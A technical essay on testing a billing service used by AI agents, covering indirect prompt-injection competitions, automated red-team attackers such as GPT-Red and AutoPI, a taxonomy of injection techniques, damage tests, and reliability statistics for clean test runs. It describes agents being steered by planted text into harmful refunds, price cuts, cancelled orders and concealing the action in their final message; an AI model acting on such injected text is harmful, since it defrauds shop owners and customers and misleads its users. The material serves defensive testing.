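*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger public competition. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and kept the agent's final message from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

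Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a stronger attacker can exceed them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, did much better than the human participants in the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

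OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. In preliminary experiments with a single opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several opponents with different weaknesses made it vary its approach.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose resistance varied widely between tests. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition, the model resisted all of them. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4% succeeded, though other attackers may do better because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. On especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

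Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is the company's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Models have improved, but the billing developer can't make every shop use the newest one.

### Success depends on the number of attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

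1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.92. An attacker who keeps trying could therefore still succeed against a model that resists 99.5% of attacks.

But real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Its result is too high when successes cluster in a few easy scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

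Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, a single attack on the model's control of a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but 200 actual attempts did so only 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a result for one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

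The formula gives too low a result when attackers learn from earlier attempts or reuse attacks that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, at least half succeeded again, so an attacker who has found a working text has much better odds than one in 200. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A developer with a limited budget should therefore attack the most resistant model on the panel, then replay any successes against the rest.

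### Covering different techniques

A red-team agent can also achieve a high success rate with one trick and leave other weaknesses untested. To measure this, Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes, depending on which part of the text does the work:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
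- how easily a filter can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation it describes
- the form of response it asks for

These classes contain 34 techniques. *Technique coverage* is the share of them that produced at least one successful attack.

Leaving out a class can make a target look more robust, but never less. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker limited to class c. The target's worst result is the minimum of R(c) over all classes, and the minimum over some of them can't be lower. For example, if a target withstands the best attackers from three classes in 90%, 85% and 40% of scenarios, a tester who skips the last class will report 85% instead of 40%.

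A red-team agent that chooses its own techniques can underuse an effective one. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

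AutoPI, which the two researchers released in November 2026, therefore works through the taxonomy systematically. It writes one attack for each of 132 variants of the techniques, then revises the attacks that fail. The table compares it on AgentDojo with two attackers that train in advance: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning. The target was the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

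| Attacker | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, all techniques | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

The budgets differ because some attackers need more resources per attempt than others. The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs of 100 attempts.

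Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority. If a developer fixed only that weakness, the success rate might collapse while many other techniques still worked.

AutoPI leads in coverage partly because its designers also created the taxonomy that it follows and is scored on. When they compared the attacks by textual similarity, which doesn't use the taxonomy, AutoPI led only on the scenarios that the fixed attack hadn't broken. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than six of 97 scenarios, and the fixed attack alone broke four, so that test barely separates the attackers.

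The developer of a service should also care about the variety of harmful effects. *ASPIRE* (2026), another automated search for weaknesses, counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 combinations, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

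### Why the service can't read intent

The billing service has no record of what a shop promised its customers, so it can't distinguish a €40 refund the shop promised from one the agent requests because of text a customer planted. Any rule that blocks the steered refund will also block the legitimate one.

The harmful actions in the competition were of this kind because Dziemian and colleagues chose actions related to the agent's current task. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read, and there is no reason for an email service to refuse such a call.

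The service can detect more by looking at patterns across many calls. Forty refunds at three in the morning would look suspicious, and the service could pause the account. An attacker can avoid that check by spacing the refunds like ordinary ones, but the attack then takes longer.

The developer can make steering harder by limiting the text that the service passes on. The successful attacks from AutoPI's search through the taxonomy had a median length of 31 words, so most wouldn't fit in a 20-character order number. The developer can use red-team agents to compare such changes. The service can't stop an attacker from emailing the shop directly, though.

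### Measuring the damage

The developer should therefore also assume that steering has succeeded and measure what the attacker can do next. A *damage test* gives a hostile script the shop agent's credentials and lets it make any calls. A model can suggest plans for the script, but the script doesn't have to persuade a target agent, so the developer can easily run thousands of attempts. The harness advances the virtual clock to when somebody would notice the attack, applies whatever remedies the shop has, and reads the remaining loss from the ledger.

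In this invented example, an attacker takes control at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The shop has 300 customers, each with a saved card and one unpaid order. The service satisfies all five billing properties and now checks that order numbers are real, but it doesn't check that a charge matches the order's price.

| Tool | Worst result after 63 hours | Added limit | Worst result with the limit |
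|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | The shop loses €3,000 | Wait 24 hours before paying, so the owner can cancel | The shop loses €2,000 |
| `create_charge` | Customers pay €60,000 too much | The amount must match the order | No overcharging |
| `list_charges` | The attacker reads all 300 payment histories | Access only to customers with an open complaint | The attacker reads only those customers' histories |
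| `send_receipt` | Unlimited emails | One receipt per charge in any 24 hours | Three emails per charge |

The refund cap works as intended. The attacker can take €1,000 on Friday evening, another just over 24 hours later, and a third just over 24 hours after that. With the waiting period, the owner can still cancel the last €1,000 on Monday.

The larger problem is that the developer capped refunds but not charges. The script adds €200 to each of the 300 orders without breaking any of the five properties. Returning that €60,000 takes about two months, because refunds are capped at €1,000 a day. The shop's owner therefore needs a way to approve corrections above the cap.

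The simplest protection may be to narrow the credentials' *scope*, the set of actions they allow. If the shop's agent only answers complaints, it doesn't need access to `create_charge`. A narrower scope also limits ordinary mistakes, which the agent can make without an attacker's influence.

Confirmations are easier to get wrong. Suppose the owner must approve every refund above €100. The script can send ten refunds of €99 and one of €10, and the shop still loses €1,000 a day. If the owner must instead approve any refund that brings the 24-hour total above €200, the unapproved loss over the weekend falls from €3,000 to €600. The service should write the approval message from its own records, because a steered agent may describe the refund misleadingly.

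OpenAI tested a real vending machine run by an AI agent that set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red steered the agent into cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. The minimum stopped the agent from giving the item away, but the owner still lost nearly all of the item's value. GPT-Red also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50. It even got the agent to cancel another customer's order, which a minimum price can't prevent.

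Limits also block some legitimate tasks. Damianakis and Psounis added three defenses that restrict what an agent can do, then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, though attacks adapted to the defenses might have done better. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. After adding a limit, the billing developer should rerun the caller panel to see which legitimate tasks now fail.

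The best models resist most attacks, but the chance that an attack succeeds depends on the shop's model and the attacker's persistence. By assuming that every attack succeeds, the developer can measure the possible damage without knowing either.

### Passing context with a call

The service can't determine the intent behind an ordinary request, but the caller's software could send more information with the request. Suppose the shop's complaint system, which the model can't edit, issues a signed permit when an employee approves a refund. The permit specifies charge A, a maximum of €20 and an expiry time. The agent includes the permit in the refund request, and the service checks the signature. If planted text then leads the agent to request a refund of charge B, the service can refuse because the permit doesn't match.

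The scaffold could also send *provenance*, a record of where each argument came from. A charge number from the shop's complaint system would deserve more trust than one from a customer's email. The service could refuse the number from the email or ask the owner to approve it.

Such information helps only if neither the attacker nor the model can forge it. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine used fake metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. If the agent fills in a field called `approved_by_owner`, an attacker who steers the agent can get it to fill in that field falsely. The developer should therefore repeat the damage test with a script that can change every field and reuse old permits, but can't sign new ones.

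Even a genuine permit can't prove that the refund is deserved. The customer may have lied about the broken kettle, or an attacker may have planted text that led another agent to approve the complaint. Many shops also won't have software that issues permits. The service can still accept their agents' refunds, but with a lower daily cap than for shops that send permits.

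## What a clean test run shows for a fixed mix of callers

Suppose the billing developer has fixed every known fault, and the next 3,000 test runs are all clean. What these runs show depends on how the developer chose them. In the best case, each run is an independent draw from the caller mix (the distribution of requests in real use), the mix stays the same, and the oracle catches every failure.

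### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the service's probability of failure on demand. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The developer can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose n independent test runs, all drawn from the same mix of callers, produce no failures. The 95% upper limit on p, the probability that a run fails, is the value for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 clean runs, it is about 0.001.

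The 95% figure means that a service that fails once in 1,000 runs would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. It isn't the probability that the service is this reliable. If each run is one request and the shops send a million requests a month, a failure probability of 0.001 would still mean about 1,000 failures a month.

Greater confidence takes more runs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that 99% confidence takes about 4,600 clean runs for a limit of 0.001 and 46,000 for 0.0001. Engineers did the larger number of runs on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. But the test cases weren't statistically representative of real demands, so the assessors couldn't calculate a reliability from them. They combined the tests with other evidence and settled on a claim of 0.001 instead of the 0.0001 originally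 required.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about future runs than it may seem. If every value of p was equally likely before testing, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 3,000 are all clean is therefore about 50%. Littlewood cites the same rule for hours of operation.

The count starts again after every fix, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood recommends treating the corrected program as a new one. Debugging also has diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system he describes, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Almost 12 times as much testing raised it to only 1,054 seconds.

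### Repeated runs of the same task

Runs with agents are seldom independent. Suppose a caller panel attempts 200 tasks ten times each, and all 2,000 runs are clean. The formula gives a limit of 0.0015. But runs of the same task start from the same records and often make similar calls, so the tenth run adds less evidence than the first.

The *effective sample size* corrects for this. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always have the same result. With k runs per task, the variance of the average result is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. A total of N runs is therefore worth about

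N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 runs are worth 2,000/5.5, or about 364. The upper limit rises to 0.0082, more than five times the original figure. For rare failures this is a cautious estimate, because some patterns of clustering would make the clean runs worth more.

Repeating each task more times adds little. With 100 runs per task, the panel's 20,000 runs would be worth about 396 independent runs, and no number of repeats could raise that figure above 400. Running 400 different tasks once each would do as well, provided the developer drew the tasks independently from the caller mix. Tasks that the developer made up don't meet that condition, however many there are.

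The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every result is the same. They could estimate it from an earlier version that failed some runs, or assume the worst case, in which ρ is 1, the panel has only 200 independent results, and the limit is 0.015.

### When the tests may be too easy

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when the tester isn't sure that the runs are independent. In Bayesian statistics, the tester starts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about p, and updates it after the tests. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the tester states only the beliefs they can justify, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the service.

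Salako and Zhao describe the runs with p, the probability that a run fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is 1, every run has the same result as the first, so a service with a failure probability of 0.0001 would have a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, no matter how long it lasted.

In their main example, the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. The possibility of negative correlation has almost no effect. With the possibility of positive correlation, each clean run at first raises the tester's confidence that p is at most 0.0001, but after enough clean runs, further ones lower it towards zero.

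This happens because either the service is reliable or the test can't show a failure. For example, the requests may all be too easy, or the stand-in card processor may fail to log second payments. Even a very reliable service fails eventually if p is above zero, so a long enough clean record becomes hard to explain by reliability alone. A test that can't show a failure would produce a clean record of any length.

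How much a clean test run shows depends on what the tester believed beforehand. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a tester who is 70% sure that a simple system has no faults. Clean runs then can't destroy the tester's confidence or make it complete. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, their formula caps that confidence at about 93%.

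A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, because they show that the test can fail. A billing developer can get some of the same reassurance from mutation testing, because catching a planted fault shows that the oracle can detect it. But the test requests may still be easier than real ones.

Even with independent runs, weak prior beliefs limit what testing can show. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability of future clean runs that fits the tester's beliefs. Suppose the billing developer is 90% sure before testing that p is at most 0.0001 and can't justify saying more. The chance that 3,000 runs are all clean is then at least 67%. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is at least 72%. After 30,000 clean runs, that lower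 bound is still only 74%, because the developer's initial belief doesn't rule out a p of exactly 0.0001.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

A test that is good at finding faults is usually bad at estimating how often they occur. A fuzzer sends far more refunds of −€100 than real callers do, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of theirs. A test drawn from the caller mix estimates that rate better but can easily miss rare faults. In the earlier example, a conventional client triggered a double payment once in 10,000 requests. A test of 3,000 such requests would miss the fault 74% of the time, while a property-based test that reuses charge numbers would probably find it in seconds.

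Adams's 1984 data on IBM products show how much faults differ in how often they surface. A third of the faults would each surface about once in 5,000 years, and the rest fell into seven more frequent classes. In the most frequent class, a fault took 19 months on average to surface, and these faults made up at most 1.1% of each product's total.

Combining the size of each class with its failure rate shows which faults matter to users. In the first product, the two classes whose faults caused failures most often held 1.9% of the faults but would cause about 66% of the failures. The class whose faults caused failures least often held 34.2% of the faults and would cause less than 1% of the failures. Fixing every fault in that last class, about a third of the total, could therefore leave reliability almost unchanged.

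The data are old, and *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post on a system safety mailing list, calls the data set tiny. According to the post, the data set is also one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. Without that information, nobody can tell a rare fault from one in a rarely used product.

The developer needs both fault-finding tests and tests that estimate reliability, but should keep their results separate. The fault-finding tests can try the worst requests anyone can think of. For the reliability estimate, the developer should fix the test distribution before starting and count every run.

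### Estimating what the tests haven't seen

Even a clean test can provide information about what it missed. Suppose the developer sends 100,000 requests from a generator with fixed settings and classifies each by tool, state of the charge and status code, counting each combination as one behaviour. Some behaviours occur thousands of times, but 12 occur only once. These 12 are called *singletons*.

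To estimate the chance that the next request shows a new behaviour, the developer can pick one of the 100,000 requests at random and pretend that it came last. Its behaviour would have been new at that point only if no other request showed it, which means that it is a singleton. The chance of picking a singleton is

12 / 100,000 = 0.00012

So the developer can expect a new behaviour about once in 8,300 requests. This figure is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

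The algebra gives nearly the same answer. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ, the expected chance of seeing a new behaviour after n tests is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of singletons is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, while the expected unseen probability is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. It is also imprecise when there are few singletons. With 12, chance alone could easily move the count by three or four.

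*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing by treating testing as the discovery of species. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest sees a few common species many times and misses many of the rare ones. Most of the information about the missing species comes from those caught only once or twice. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it causes corresponds to the insect's species.

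Böhme ran American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) on an image library and counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them singletons (paths seen only once). The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was seven in a million. After 24 hours, only 95 singletons remained and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide, because it fell from 18 minutes at 12 hours to 31 seconds at 24 hours even though discoveries had become rarer.

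The estimate covers only behaviours the generator can produce. If the generator never sends two refunds at the same moment, you can't use a low estimate to predict what happens when two agents send refunds simultaneously.

### Fuzzers that change their own sampling

Good–Turing also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed during the test. AFL and other coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that did something new and try variations of them. For example, after an unusual refund reaches new code, the fuzzer sends many similar refunds, which makes related behaviours more likely. The resulting error is called *adaptive bias*.

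The error can be large early in a run. Ten minutes into Böhme's test of the image library, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. Predictions made after the first hour were much more accurate. Böhme argues that the bias shrinks over time because the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries and so changes its sampling less.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analysed this bias mathematically in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and proposed two classes of estimators that account for it. More simply, the billing developer can use an adaptive fuzzer to look for faults, then a generator with fixed settings for the estimate. The second test takes little compute when no model is involved.

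A different problem arises when one test can show several behaviours. If a single request reaches ten new lines of code, the developer will count ten singletons, though only one test discovered anything. The Good–Turing estimate, singletons divided by tests, then gives the expected number of new lines per test, which can be much higher than the chance that a test finds any. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme developed an estimator that accounts for these connections. Its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who waited for Good–Turing to fall below a chosen risk would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used the new estimator.

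### How much is left to find

The number of singletons, behaviours seen only once, can also help estimate the total number of behaviours. Chao1, a common formula, adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of singletons and f₂ is the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. A large f₁ and a small f₂ suggest that a lot of behaviours have not been found yet.

In Böhme's example, this formula erred in both directions. After 12 hours, with 447 singletons and 70 paths seen twice, it gave a total of about 6,370 paths, almost a fifth higher than the estimate of 5,408 after a week. After 24 hours, it gave about 5,200, which was lower than the 5,392 paths AFL had found by the end of the week.

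Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true total for a large program. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues explain in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that analysing the code without running it gives an upper limit, but can't determine in general whether a fuzzer can reach a particular piece of code.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, set out a way to check 12 estimators. Their paper is a registered report, which describes a study before its results are known. They planned two tests:

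- Generate large artificial programs with known amounts of unreachable code, then see whether the true total lies within each estimator's 90% confidence interval.
- Fuzz 32 real programs and group the results into periods of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes. The choice of period is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give much the same total either way.

Later work gives little reason to trust the estimators. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* that they can be unstable and often overestimate reachable coverage, whereas earlier evaluations found that they usually underestimate it. The researchers didn't get better estimates by choosing statistical distributions that fit the discoveries more closely.

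The billing service's developer can avoid the problem by listing the behaviours in advance where possible. The table of refund transitions had seven possible combinations, so the developer can count how many the tests have reached.

### The largest effect not yet seen

Some failures vary in size. Suppose `refund` takes slightly longer to refuse a request when the charge exists. If the difference is large enough, an outsider can measure it and work out which charge numbers are real. The developer would want to know how much larger the difference could get than the largest one the tests have found.

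Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this kind of question with the statistics of rare extremes in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*. Their fuzzer ran a program twice with the same public input but different secrets, and compared how many instructions each run took. They then fitted a distribution to only the largest differences. This distribution can support a worst-case limit if it has a fixed upper end, but may not if its tail shrinks slowly.

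In one example, a password check, the largest difference in the first 3,226 runs was 69 instructions, and only 13 runs exceeded the threshold for counting as extreme. From those 13, the method predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 runs, with an interval from 48 to 99. The actual maximum was 96. The method did worse for the next 1,000 runs. It predicted a maximum of 43, with an interval that ended at 50, but the actual maximum was 84.

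Across all experiments, the method beat simpler statistical methods in 14.3% of cases and tied with them in 64.2%. It is better suited to deciding when to stop a fuzzer than to guaranteeing a limit. It also needs a quantity that varies by degree. A double payment either happens or doesn't, so a test with no double payment has no near misses to extrapolate from.

### New behaviour and new failure

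A fuzzer that finds more behaviour usually finds more bugs. Böhme (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found. But most new behaviours are harmless, and a failure can occur without any behaviour the fuzzer counts as new, as with the second €30 refund on a €50 charge.

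Böhme's *STADS* includes the oracle's verdict in the definition of a behaviour, or "species", so a correct refund and an excessive one count as different species even if they follow the same path. As long as no test has failed, every failing species is still unseen. He therefore treats the estimated chance of seeing a new species as an upper bound on the chance that the next test reveals a failure, provided that the oracle can detect it.

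That estimate can be badly wrong when a service has few behaviours. Suppose a service pays a refund correctly 999 times in 1,000 and pays it twice the other time. A test of 1,000 independent requests has a 37% chance of missing the double payment. If the test misses it, no behaviour has occurred exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the probability of an unseen behaviour as zero, when it is actually 0.001. The zero-failure bound gives 0.003, which is correct as an upper limit.

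The zero-failure bound can also be lower than the estimated chance of a new behaviour. If all 100,000 requests in the earlier example were clean, the bound on the chance of a failure would be about 0.00003, a quarter of that estimate. The developer can use the singletons to decide whether to keep exploring, and the zero-failure bound to say how often the service might fail for callers who send requests in the same proportions as the generator.

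## What can be claimed when the mix of callers changes

The zero-failure bound assumes that real callers send requests in the same proportions as the tests. With AI agents, those proportions can shift suddenly when a company releases a new model or an attacker finds text that steers an existing one. If the mix can change without limit, only an exhaustive test run can support a useful claim about the probability of failure. A limit on the change makes such a claim possible with fewer tests, but the developer has to justify the limit.

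### One failing request is enough

A deterministic service always gives the same response to the same request in the same state. Its probability of failure on demand is Σ F(x) · P(x), where F(x) is 1 if request x fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one request, x₀, fails.

1. Nothing restricts the mix, so an attacker can send x₀ every time. Then P(x₀) = 1, and every other request has probability 0.
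2. The sum is F(x₀) · 1 = 1.
3. A probability can't exceed 1, so this is the worst case.

The worst-case failure probability is 0 if no request fails and 1 if any request does, because an attacker can send only that request. A test that finds no failures can't show which is true unless it covers every request in every state. For example, with 20 charges and refund amounts from €0.01 to €1,000, there are two million possible refund requests. If one of them fails, a test of 3,000 different requests chosen at random will miss it 99.85% of the time. The developer can then claim a failure probability below 0.001 for callers who choose at random, but an attacker who knows the failing request can make the service fail every time.

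The same argument covers failures that take several calls, such as a charge followed by two excessive refunds. If x stands for a whole session, the attacker sends only sessions that contain those three calls, and every session fails. But the attacker must recreate the starting conditions each time, so a fault that needs a charge more than a year old can occur only as often as such charges exist.

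Some services respond partly at random, which makes F(x) a probability between 0 and 1. For example, two simultaneous refunds might both succeed once in 1,000 tries, depending on timing. The sum is an average of these probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which an attacker reaches by sending only the worst request. Here that maximum is 0.001 per try, but an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

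### Limiting how far the mix can move

Write P(x) for the test mix and P′(x) for the new one. If no request becomes more than L times as common as it was in testing, each term of the sum grows at most L-fold, so

Σ F(x) · P′(x) ≤ L · Σ F(x) · P(x)

A failure probability of 0.001 becomes at most 0.02 if L is 20.

Another way to measure the change is the *total variation distance* d, the share of calls you would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. In the worst case, all the replacements fail and none of the calls they replace did, which adds d to the failure probability. If d is 0.05, a failure probability of 0.001 rises to at most 0.051.

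The two bounds can differ greatly. In the invented refund example, repeated refunds made up 0.01% of a conventional client's requests and 5% of an agent's, so L is 500. The bound using L is 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, which is exactly the agent's failure probability. The distance d is 0.2, so the distance bound is 0.2001, about four times the actual probability. The distance bound is also of little use for very reliable services. If a service fails once in a million requests, a d of 0.05 raises the limit to about 0.05.

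*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the L-fold bound to whole classes of request. In its example, 3,000 tests across five classes all pass, but only six of them fall in the rarest class. If real requests arrive in the same proportions, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per request is about 0.001. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of requests to 10.2%, it becomes 51 times as common. Multiplying the limit by 51 gives 0.051, which is about what 59 passing tests would give if the proportions had stayed the same. A more exact calculation gives 0.04.

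A relatively small number of extra tests solves this. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, the limit after the same change returns to about 0.001. The worst case is then a rise of ten percentage points in another class, which had only 234 tests, and the limit is about 0.0023. With 300 more tests of every class, the limit stays at 0.001 as long as no class gains more than ten percentage points.

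By the same formula, 3,000 clean tests of each class keep the limit at 0.001 for any mix of the classes. The table of refund transitions had seven possible combinations, so this would take 21,000 calls, which a fuzzer can send in minutes. The limit depends on Bishop and Povyakalo's assumption that requests within a class keep the proportions they had in testing. An attacker who finds the one failing amount in a class and sends nothing else breaks this assumption, so the worst-case argument still applies.

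Ordinary users can break it too because, as Zhao points out, people make the same request in many forms, and a model may handle some forms worse than others. The tester therefore needs to know how common each form is, or use the worst result over a set of plausible frequencies.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, take this worst-case approach to the mix itself. They give each part of a program a range of possible shares and choose tests that work well even for the worst mix within those ranges. The billing developer could set such ranges too:

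| Type of call | Highest failure probability | Largest share of calls | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refund | 0.01 | 5% | 5% |
| First refund | 0.001 | 35% | 35% |
| Look-up | 0.0001 | 95% | 60% |

To find the worst mix, the developer raises the share of the least reliable type to its maximum, then does the same for the next least reliable, until the shares add up to 100%. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.00091, provided the actual shares stay within the assumed ranges.

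Developers can also measure a change in the mix of callers by how often each piece of code runs, which coverage tools already record. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with two branches of equal length. If the tests take one branch 99% of the time but real use splits evenly, the average failure bound rises 17-fold. The bound doesn't rise at all in the reverse case, where the tests split evenly and real use takes one branch 99% of the time. Spreading tests evenly therefore offers some protection against an unknown mix.

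The calculation assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its line runs. A missing refund limit fits neither assumption, because no line of code contains it.

### Whether anyone can know L or d

The L-fold bound fails for behaviour that never occurred in testing. If P(x) is 0 and a new agent sends x even once in a million calls, no finite L is large enough. A request with the invented order number 1234-b was one example until a simulated agent tried it.

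The distance bound still works, because requests that the tests never sent count towards d. The developer can also combine the two bounds. If 1% of the new calls are of kinds that the tests never sent, and every other kind is at most 20 times as common as in testing, the failure probability is at most 20 × 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.03.

Nobody can know L or d for future callers. For past callers, the developer can estimate both from logs, but only by grouping requests into classes, because most exact requests are too rare for their frequencies to be estimated individually. Grouping hides some of the change. For example, suppose refunds remain a quarter of all calls, but every refund is now for the one amount that fails. The class frequencies are unchanged, but the true d is about 0.25. Estimates from classes therefore tend to be too low, while the developer needs values that are no lower than the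 true ones.

For some classes, the developer can enforce L instead of predicting it. If second refunds on a charge made up 0.1% of test calls, the service could hold them for approval once they reach 2% of the calls it accepts. No mix of callers could then make them more than 20 times as common as they were in testing. However, a shop with unusually many second refunds in a week would have to wait for approval, and an attacker could still choose which refunds to send within the 2% limit.

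Zhao suggests attaching such conditions to the claim. In one example, a company accepts a version of its support chatbot only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures in billing conversations is below 2.5%. The company also states which customers and version the claim covers, how long it is valid, and how much may change before somebody has to reassess it. A change to the service, the mix of callers or the oracle can invalidate the old evidence.

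### Limits that stay valid while callers change

The developer can count failures as real calls arrive instead of predicting the mix. The usual 95% limit is poorly suited to this because it assumes the developer checks only once, after a number of calls fixed in advance. A developer who checks every morning and reports the best result has many chances to be misled. The usual formula also assumes that the failure probability stays the same.

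A *confidence sequence* is a series of limits, one after each call, that are all correct at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. The developer can look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. Some confidence sequences also let the failure probability change from call to call. Write qₜ for the probability, just before call t arrives, that the service will fail on it, given everything that has happened so far. The sequence then gives a limit on the average so far:

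(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple formula. If a share A of the first n calls failed, the upper limit is

U = A + B/n, where B = √[(n/4 + ρ) · (2 ln(1/δ) + ln((n/4 + ρ)/ρ))]

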